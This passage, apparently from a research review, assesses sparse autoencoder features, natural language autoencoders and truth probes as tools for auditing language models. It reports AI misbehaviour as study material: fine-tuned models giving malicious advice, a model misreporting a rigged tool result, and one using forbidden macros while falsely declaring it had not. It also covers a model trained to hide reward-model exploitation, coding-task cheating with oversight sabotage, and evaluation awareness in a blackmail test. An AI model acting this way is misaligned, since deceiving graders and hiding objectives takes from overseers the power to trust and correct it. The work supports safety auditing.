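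Average sensitivity fell from 92–94% in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 85–87% in those of about a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a "math" feature may not activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature does instead. A team that uses a larger dictionary to get more precise labels may find that its general warning features miss more of the cases they should catch.

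### Is the label at fault, or the feature?

A low score can mean that the explainer wrote a bad label or that the feature has no pattern to describe. *DECODE* is a tool for telling these two cases apart. In its case study, three interpretability researchers sorted the 16,384 features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they could see 20 activating passages, labels from three explainers, and each label's scores, including detection and fuzzing. The table gives the range across the three researchers.

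| Category | What the researcher found | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the passages | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no common pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a shared spelling or word form | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic or tone | 1–4% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | under 0.4% |

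If this is roughly right, better explainers would fix only a small share of the failures. Auditors would deal with noisy features by retraining the SAE or dropping those features from the audit.

The percentages are rough. Each researcher assigned final categories by hand to about 100 features or fewer, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. To check the results, one of the tool's developers built a reference set of 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Against this set, the hand-made labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's labels had only 0.23 to 0.29. The set contains many difficult cases and reflects one person's reading of the categories. However, all three researchers agreed on the main source of failure.

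The results for scores alone are more worrying for automated audits. When the developers replaced the researchers with fixed score thresholds, the thresholds classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and only 10% as noisy. In their sessions, the researchers recognised 67–87% of the noisy features as noisy.

These results look much worse than those of Tian and colleagues, but the two studies examined different groups of features. *DECODE* covers a whole dictionary, while Tian and colleagues kept only fairly common features that still worked on short passages, and then looked at those with high label scores. Almost half of a dictionary's features may be noise even if most of its best ones are reliable.

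### Twelve features in a study of taste

The lowest figures come from research with a different purpose. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of people's taste in jokes, stories, news articles and mathematical proofs can be put into words. The researchers collected 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts. One of their methods for finding criteria trains an SAE, keeps the features that best predict which texts people preferred, and has a language model describe what the texts that activate each feature have in common.

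They also checked how faithful such descriptions were. For twelve features, a judge model scored how well texts fit the written description, and the researchers measured the rank correlation between these scores and the feature's activation. Rank correlation is 1 if the two put the texts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.00 and 0.11 for eleven features and 0.24 for the other, so how well a text fit the description barely predicted how active the feature was.

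Spangher and colleagues attribute this to failed naming, which leaves open whether the features themselves are meaningful. Taste may also be unusually hard to name. A feature that helps predict whether readers like a story could combine pace, tone and a twist in the ending, which the explainer would have to fit into a phrase. Labels for "measles" or "French text" should do much better. "Misinformation" probably falls in between, since it depends on a text's claims and whether they are true.

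A low correlation between a label and a feature can come from the label, the judge or both. In a separate check without SAE features, the researchers took 89 written descriptions of text properties, measured each property with a text pattern or a judge model, and inspected a sample by hand. Only 47 of the measurements tracked the property they were meant to measure. In one failure, the judge labeled 99% of jokes "cheap or overused", probably because it processed them one at a time and had no information about which jokes were common.

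### Would an untrained model pass?

Heap and colleagues (2025) tested whether label scores show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. If they do, the scores should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing, so the team trained SAEs on models with random weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the overall scores were similar to those for trained models in several of the settings tested.

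When a random network receives real text, its activations still depend on the tokens. An SAE can therefore pick out the activations produced by "measles", and an explainer can correctly label the feature "the word measles", even though the network contains no information about the disease.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. One version kept the feature directions at their random starting values, and another used a random rule for when each feature activates. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, measured by Paulo and colleagues' method, and 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstruction.

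Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that such scores may not distinguish what a model has learned from structure that was there without training. A trained model's features may still reflect real learning. I think an auditor who only wants an alarm for a word or topic doesn't need to know where the feature came from, provided that it responds to the right texts. But a high label score gives an auditor no evidence that the model represented a claim as false. A sensible precaution is to run the same label tests on a randomised copy of the model and report both scores.

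### Would a second dictionary have the same features?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different features, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Even two SAEs that do equally well on standard tests can contain different features, which is the point of the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

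Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained dictionaries from three random starting points on small artificial datasets where the true features are known. They counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary feature pointed in nearly the same direction. For 55% of the true features, recovery depended on the starting point, even though the average closeness of the match across all features varied by at most about 0.005. They did not test real language models, so the 55% figure may not apply to them.

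A missing feature is therefore weak evidence about the model. If a dictionary has no feature for dosage advice, another training run might have produced one. Two auditors could also examine the same model and report different lists of active features without either making a mistake.

A feature that passes its tests works as a detector whether or not a second dictionary would contain it, but the auditor has to test that feature in the dictionary it comes from and repeat the tests after any retraining. Finding the same feature in several dictionaries would suggest that it is stable, though as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, recurrence does not show that its label is right.

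The scores also vary when the same SAE is retested. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests, partly by rerunning it with different random seeds. Two of its measures failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. A small difference between two SAEs' scores may therefore be due to chance.

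### What a label should pass before an audit relies on it

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's label. A label supported only by selected activating passages has weak support. It has moderate support if it predicts which unseen texts will activate the feature and which won't. Stronger support requires testing the label on difficult negative examples and counterexamples, and the label must also distinguish the feature from similar ones.

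The unseen texts should include some that the auditor found or wrote from the label alone, because texts collected for activating the feature can't show what it misses. The number of texts also matters, since a feature that makes no mistakes on 30 texts could still have a true error rate of almost 10%.

Near-miss texts separate the label from its closest rivals by changing one property at a time. For "medical misinformation", the auditor could begin with these:

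| Test text | Expected | If the result is wrong, the feature may track |
|---|---|---|
| "High-dose vitamin D cures measles." | active | an alarmed tone, which this text lacks |
| "It is a myth that high-dose vitamin D cures measles." | silent | the wording of the claim |
| "Vitamin D helps the body absorb calcium." | silent | vitamins or health in general |
| "The moon landing was filmed in a studio." | silent | false or conspiratorial claims on any subject |

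Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that a feature that appears to detect reasoning may instead respond to cue words that usually accompany it. They test this by inserting those words into other text and by using a language model to search for counterexamples. An auditor could similarly insert "doctors don't want you to know" into a correct answer and check whether the misinformation feature activates.

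The label then needs testing on the kind of text the audit will cover. Explainers usually label features from short pieces of general web text, whereas a clinic's chatbot writes long replies full of drug names to patients who make spelling mistakes. The clinic could take a few hundred real replies, have staff mark which ones fit the label, and calculate the feature's sensitivity and precision. If replies that fit the label are rare, the auditor needs to add more of them to the sample and then correct the precision for their true frequency.

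More than one person should make the final check. In the *DECODE* study, each of the three researchers' results alone had an F1 score of about 0.4 against the reference set, while their combined results reached 0.62. Most of the gain came from having more features labelled by hand. The order of work also mattered. One researcher read the machine's suggestions before the passages and later reversed three judgements. The two who studied the passages first did not have this problem. An audit for medical misinformation also needs someone with medical training, because an interpretability researcher may recognise the pattern in a set of passages without knowing which claims are false. The work is manageable if the audit uses only a few features. Building the *DECODE* reference set took about eight hours for 233 features, or roughly two minutes each.

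## What has inspecting activations found that reading answers did not?

The best results from inspecting activations are about whole models. Researchers compared a model before and after training, or investigated odd behaviour they had already noticed, and used the activations to find something that was not obvious from the answers.

### Features that rise after training on bad advice

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's behavior on subjects far from those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious replies to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

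The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. It then wrote three sets of answers for each subject, one correct, one with obvious mistakes and one with subtle mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and tested it on 44 questions that might bring out malicious, illegal or unethical replies. Copies trained on bad advice gave such replies whatever subject the advice covered, while copies trained on good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

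Reading the answers was enough to find this misbehaviour. To learn what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

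They labelled the strongest of the ten features "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety rules) that ask the model to play a character. Six of the other nine were related to sarcasm. Among the models they examined, the rise in the toxic-persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one.

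None of the ten feature labels mentions medicine or misinformation, even though some of the models had learned bad health advice. An auditor watching only a feature labelled "medical misinformation" might have noticed nothing. Steering with the toxic-persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, so a feature that identifies a badly trained model may be a poor detector of false claims.

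In two experiments, the toxic-persona feature became more active while the misalignment score on the 44 questions was still zero. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training answers in different proportions. The score rose above zero when 25% of the health answers were bad, or 75% of the code answers, but the feature rose substantially at only 5%. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored zero, but the feature was more active than before.

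These results are the best evidence that a feature can give early warning, but a score of zero on 44 questions doesn't show that every behavioural test would have missed the problem. Other tests did catch the cheating model, which had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The personas also left clues in text. When the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, to give bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona.

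OpenAI also knew which feature to watch, because it had already found it in models that misbehaved openly. In a harder version, the researchers ignored the 44 questions and ranked features using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic-persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to pick them out from the rest. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward because the misbehaviour was known, common and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was brief.

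### The good-advice control

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicated the result on two small, downloadable models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers fine-tuned both on bad medical advice. For each model, they averaged the activations at the last token before the reply and subtracted the original version's average from the fine-tuned version's. They ranked 131,072 SAE features by how closely their directions matched this difference.

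The researchers used automatic labels, steering and their own reading to pick ten features that seemed relevant to misalignment from each model's top 200. Llama's ten included features for jailbreaks, manipulation and scams, while Qwen's included features for sarcasm, fictional villains and climate-change denial. The Llama feature that best matched the whole change had a cosine similarity of 0.134 with it, where 1 means the same direction, so none of Llama's ten came close to describing the change on its own.

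Many of the same features also rose when the researchers fine-tuned the models on good medical advice. They generally rose more after bad advice, but the author reports being "surprised and confused" that they rose so much after good advice.

This control shows that a rise in a feature's activation is weaker evidence of a fault in the training than it first appears. Suppose a jailbreak feature has an average activation of 0.2 in the original model, 0.9 after training on bad advice and 0.6 after training on good advice. Activation rises by 0.7 with bad advice and by 0.4 with good advice, so only the remaining 0.3 might be due to the advice being bad. An auditor who didn't have the good-advice figure would attribute the full 0.7 to the bad advice, which is more than twice what the comparison supports.

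The result is compatible with OpenAI's, because a feature can rise after any fine-tuning and still rise enough more after bad advice to separate the two groups. But the auditor needs some models fine-tuned on good advice to set the threshold. If a clinic buys a fine-tuned chatbot and finds the jailbreak feature higher than in the original model, it can't tell from that alone whether something is wrong. It would need to compare the chatbot with a second copy of the original model, fine-tuned in the same way on sound advice, which few buyers could get.

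Nobody has established why the features rise after good advice. The write-up suggests, with "extremely low confidence", that the original chat model strongly suppresses them and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens this suppression. A commenter who had worked on the original emergent-misalignment research agreed that this fits other results. That research had found very low but non-zero misalignment after training on secure code. The commenter added that fine-tuning on a narrow task may make a model worse in general, including at behaving as an assistant should. If so, part of the rise after good advice reflects a slight but real deterioration.

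Chance is a less likely explanation for which features rise. The researchers fine-tuned each model from three random starting points. For Llama, 145 of the top 200 features appeared in all three runs, including all ten that the researchers had picked out. For Qwen, 158 did, including five of the ten.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant became less active. An audit that looks only for active warning features would miss the second change. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that affected misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

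### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, presents an alternative to interpreting features one by one. In May 2026, the company released the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

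$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description, $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

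The loss does not reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early runs without this step, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To check whether the final descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that it depended mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

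### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and described the user as really a native Russian speaker. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the user's mention of vodka to champagne.

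The researchers looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language early and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Anyone reading the answers could see the Russian, but the descriptions helped explain where it came from.

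In a second case, from an automated behavioural test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive.

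They tested this explanation from the NLA with an attribution graph, which estimates how much different SAE features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

NLA descriptions also showed signs of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

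Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation and had a grading model read the NLA's description of each token. They counted a conversation if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of conversations met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion of being tested. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

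Nobody can check directly what the model recognised, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on each, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This is reasonable evidence that the NLA picks up something the text leaves out, but the exact percentages mean little because they depend on the choice of 50 tokens and on counting a single mention as enough.

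On the blackmail test, reading the text revealed the model's suspicion in more conversations than the NLA did, apparently because the 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where the model voiced it. Even for tokens right next to such a passage, the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test.

In a later audit, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. The NLA descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. A careful reader could have noticed the macro and the false declaration in the code without an NLA, but not the apparent intent to mislead a grader.

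### The hidden-objective game

Planting an objective in a model allows a stricter test, because the researchers know what the auditor should find. In 2025 Marks and colleagues built such a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training.

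The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. It then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. A person reading its answers might notice the chocolate or the missing advice to see a doctor, but the auditor's task is to find their common cause.

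According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successful audits of this model depended on access to its training data. Bricken and colleagues had found that AI auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model. The auditors failed when the SAE's training text left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as a search tool for incriminating text.

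The new experiment removed that help by training both an SAE and an NLA on general text. The auditor, an AI agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6), could talk to the model and use different combinations of the SAE, the NLA and a search of the training data. A run succeeded if the agent established that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

SAEs did not reliably raise the success rate in any combination. They produced features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. Agents with the NLA sometimes identified the cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of that reply mentioned known biases of reward models.

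The success rate was still low. *We Can Now Read What Claude Is Thinking. Kind Of*, a commentary on the work, puts it at 12–15% with NLAs and under 3% without. Those figures presumably refer to agents that could not search the training data, because agents given only the first-stage training documents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once, and NLAs did not help them. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

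The NLA also had an advantage over an SAE because its modules started as copies of the model under audit, and so contained what that model had learned about the fictional study. The researchers think training the NLA brought out this knowledge. An auditor would build an NLA for a real model the same way, so the advantage is legitimate, but it makes it harder to tell how much of a description came from the activation. The results also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific habits but never the connection to reward models.

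### How much of a description can an auditor trust?

NLA descriptions often include false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's general theme were more often true than specific ones, and that statements repeated across several tokens were more reliable. They could check these claims against the passage, but there is no such text to check when a description concerns the model's unspoken reasoning.

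Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined whether a good reconstruction is evidence for the details. The test used an NLA that anyone can download, built for Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured reconstruction by

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - f}{1 - f},$$

where $\cos(\hat{h}, h)$ measures how closely the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ points in the same direction as the real one, and $f$ is the average for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The NLA scored 0.84, which cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's figures for variance explained.

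Dingeto then had a language model change one specific claim at a time and measured how far the score fell. For example, a description might say the user is asking about vitamin D and measles. If changing "vitamin D" to "vitamin C" barely lowers the score, the original good score was not evidence for vitamin D in particular. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims, about 2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

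Dingeto points out that the 2% is a lower bound because the test often misses grounded claims. In one control, where the topic was known to be in the activation, the test found it only 28% of the time. If it missed grounded claims at the same rate everywhere, the true share would be 7 or 8%, which is still small. An ungrounded claim may also happen to be true.

Dingeto puts more weight on the difference between gist and detail. Paraphrasing a description lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. Linear probes also recovered the gist of a passage from single activations about three times as accurately as they recovered specific facts. Many of the details apparently could not be read from the activations, at least by this kind of method.

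In Dingeto's experiments on small models trained on artificial stories, the NLA's two modules developed a private code in all five runs of standard training. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the NLA described Mia at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words. Anthropic's paraphrasing check might not detect such a code, because a paraphrase would still mention a market and a mirror.

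None of this undermines the explanation for the Russian answers, which was based on a broad theme repeated across many tokens and on faulty examples in the training data. But it does limit what an NLA can contribute to the audit of a single answer, which may depend on a detail such as whether a clinic's chatbot internally represented a dose as 10 or 100 milligrams.

### From leads to monitors

The successful audits were about a model's training or its general tendencies. None of them established from activations alone that a particular answer was false or broke a rule. The activations gave the researchers a lead, which they had to confirm with training records, an attribution graph, a changed prompt or a comparison model. The hidden-objective game is a partial exception, because the agents could name the cause from the NLA and conversation alone, but the researchers already knew the right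 answer.

Anthropic's interpretability team now has two safety priorities. One is tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey's examples include AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on real targets and trying to cover up forbidden actions. The explanation in such cases may depend on reasoning that the model never wrote down. The other priority is monitoring activations for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors has become more urgent.

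The amount of text NLAs generate also limits how they can be used. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing each token of a 200-token answer at one layer would take about 100,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors of long conversations therefore have to choose which parts to read, and the blackmail test showed that a random choice can miss the passage that matters.

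## Does an active "medical misinformation" feature mean the answer is false?

Suppose a clinic checks its chatbot's answers one at a time, using a feature labelled "medical misinformation" whose label has passed the usual tests. The feature is active during answer A, which claims that high-dose vitamin D cures measles. How much evidence this gives that the answer is false depends on which of at least four things the feature tracks.

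### What the feature might be tracking

The feature may track a topic. Answers A and B both discuss a false cure for measles, so a topic feature would be active on both. The auditor would learn only that the conversation was about a subject on which misinformation is common.

The feature may track a style, such as alarmed writing. Both answers are calm, so a feature for that style would not activate on either. OpenAI's toxic-persona feature was close to a style feature.

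The feature may track the model's representation that a claim is false. This is plausible because activations on true and false statements often differ consistently. If the model has learned that vitamin D does not cure measles, the feature should be active on answer A. Answer B is harder to predict because it repeats the claim to deny it. The feature might be active while B restates the claim but inactive by the end of the sentence. An auditor who takes the maximum over tokens would then flag B, while one who reads only the last token would not.

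Finally, the feature may track falsehood itself, as its label suggests, but only as far as the model's knowledge matches the facts. Any feature's activation depends on the model's weights and the text it has processed, not directly on the facts about measles. If health authorities change a recommended dose tomorrow, an answer that was correct today becomes wrong, but the model's activations on it stay the same.

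| What the feature tracks | Answer A (false) | Answer B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The topic of false cures | active | active |
| An alarmed style | silent | silent |
| What the model represents as false, if it has learned the facts | active | silent, or briefly active |
| What the model represents as false, if it has learned that vitamin D cures measles | silent | active |
| Actual falsehood | active | silent |

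In the fourth row the feature works exactly as intended and the alarm still gives the wrong result on both answers.

### When the model has learned the falsehood

Here, a model "believes" a false claim if it represents the claim in the same way as the true claims it has learned. Such a belief gives no internal sign that it is false. The practical question is how many of a model's errors are of this kind.

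Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tried to separate errors caused by strong associations from other errors. They gave two small open models 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and collected the wrong answers. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model from passing information from the subject's name to the point where it produces the answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant that the error came from a strong association with the subject, such as answering "Chicago" because Obama's name so often appears near it. If the predictions changed little, the model was closer to guessing.

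One of the models, Llama 3 8B, made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing detectors, which use either activations or the model's confidence, separated the unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For the associated errors, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, so some detectors did no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, true or not.

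Some of that overlap comes from the method, which selects errors that depend on the subject as much as correct answers do. But these errors and correct answers also looked alike when the researchers corrupted other parts of the computation. When the researchers trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong, it learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

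Associated errors were more common on popular subjects, making up 1% of answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 14% of answers about the most-viewed. This is a problem for auditing health myths, which tend to concern familiar things. For example, doctors often give vitamin A to children with measles, so "vitamin" and "measles" often appear together in sound medical writing. That strong association could lead a model to an error about vitamin D, which a detector of knowledge gaps would miss.

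Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with a different method in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They asked models each trivia question 30 times and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. A probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that produced many different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 for recognising those on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer.

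Researchers can also plant a false belief in a model with invented documents, as they did for the hidden-objective game. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested such models with a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. All the planted claims in one category and some in another passed as genuine knowledge, even in a version of the test that made planted claims easier to catch. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into SAE features, some tracked how normal a statement sounded and others tracked hypothetical scenarios. The probe can therefore reject a planted claim because it sounds odd, so a rejection does not show that the model disbelieves the claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that one cannot assume fine-tuning has produced the intended belief, and that checking for it is as hard as checking for any other belief.

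Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question. On some kinds of question, including ones the model mostly got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. In those cases, the activations held information about the right answer that the model's usual reply did not reflect. A feature that tracked this information could catch many false answers, but the auditor could not easily tell which ones it had missed.

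### Do truth probes work on new wording and new tasks?

A truth probe is a linear probe trained on statements marked true or false. It should tell true statements from false ones better than an SAE feature that happens to have a suitable label, because its builder chose the examples and optimised the direction for that task. If truth probes fail when the wording or the task changes, an auditor has little reason to expect the feature to do better.

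Answer B is a denial, and truth probes have misclassified denials. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about zero, which means they reliably classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Such a probe would correctly flag answer A but would also wrongly flag "vitamin D does not cure measles".

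This happens because the early layers don't fully separate truth from the presence of the word "not". At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, and one that negation doesn't affect accounted for about 10%. By the middle layers, the second direction dominates and the probes handle negation well. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing a later layer, but has to test for it first, because the early probes do very well on simple statements.

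Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions were reliable mainly when the model was recalling facts. They were weaker when checking a statement took several steps, as in counting or arithmetic. This matters for clinics because calculating a dose from a child's weight requires arithmetic. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, so a probe fitted with that instruction may not match one fitted without it.

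A chatbot's false answers are more likely to come from telling users what they want to hear. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. They asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions, then asked them again with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise (a PhD, for instance) and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie.

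Probes trained on one type of ordinary truth, such as definitions, facts about the world or facts about fictional characters, also worked well on the other types, but their AUROC on sycophantic lies was only about 0.55. If a user writes "I'm a nurse, and I've seen vitamin D cure measles", a model could give a different answer from the one it gives everyone else, and a probe trained on plain facts would probably miss the switch. Some of these switches may not be lies, since a model could also treat a user's PhD as evidence and change its estimate.

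A probe trained on all the types together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on every type. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that a general truth direction exists and that training on a narrow set of examples fails to find it. An auditor would therefore need to collect examples of each way the chatbot might go wrong, which loses some of the convenience of a ready-made feature.

Orgad and colleagues are less optimistic about a general direction. They trained probes on ten datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, film reviews and other tasks, and tested each probe on the other nine. Most did better than chance. But the probabilities the model assigned to its own words usually predicted its errors just as well, so on new tasks the probes rarely added information beyond what was already in the output. Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual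 questions.

Results in the same experiments depended heavily on which part of the reply was examined. For one model's trivia answers, AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the end of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Averaging a feature over a whole reply could therefore dilute a good signal.

Changes in wording can also make probes less accurate. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements and added typing errors, reordered the clauses or translated them into French and Spanish. On simple statements the AUROC began at 0.96 or higher, and it fell as the text became less like ordinary written English. They trained new probes on the altered text each time, so the drop came from the model's representations rather than from probes trained on the wrong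 examples. The exception was negation, which did not hurt their non-linear probe. This fits the finding that later layers represent negation properly. A chatbot would not make some of these changes, such as adding random punctuation, but one used by a clinic may well need to answer patients in Spanish.

It is unclear whether larger models will fix this. In Haller and colleagues' tests, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost the most when the wording changed. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalised well and that more capable models represented truth more consistently under negation. All these experiments used open models far weaker than the best of late 2026.

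### What happens when someone tells the model to lie

If a feature tracked the truth of a statement, instructions about how to answer should have little effect on it. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this with SAEs for two open models in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. They asked each model whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true or false. One version of the prompt told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly 97% of the time with the neutral prompt and 10% with the deceptive one.

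The statements, and so their truth, stayed the same under every prompt, but the features changed. The average feature values hardly differed between the honest and neutral prompts (their cosine similarity stayed above 0.95), while the deceptive prompt shifted them sharply, especially between layers 10 and 16. At layer 16, one of the two most sensitive features was active almost only when the prompt asked for honesty. At layer 32, the pattern reversed, with strong activation under the deceptive prompt.

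These features could be tracking the model's plan to answer wrongly, or only the words "honest" and "dishonest" in the prompt. Long and colleagues did not alter the features to find out which, but an auditor who found them in a dictionary might reasonably call them "truthful" and "deceptive". Linear probes in the same study predicted whether the model would reply "True" or "False" under all three prompts, not whether the statement was true.

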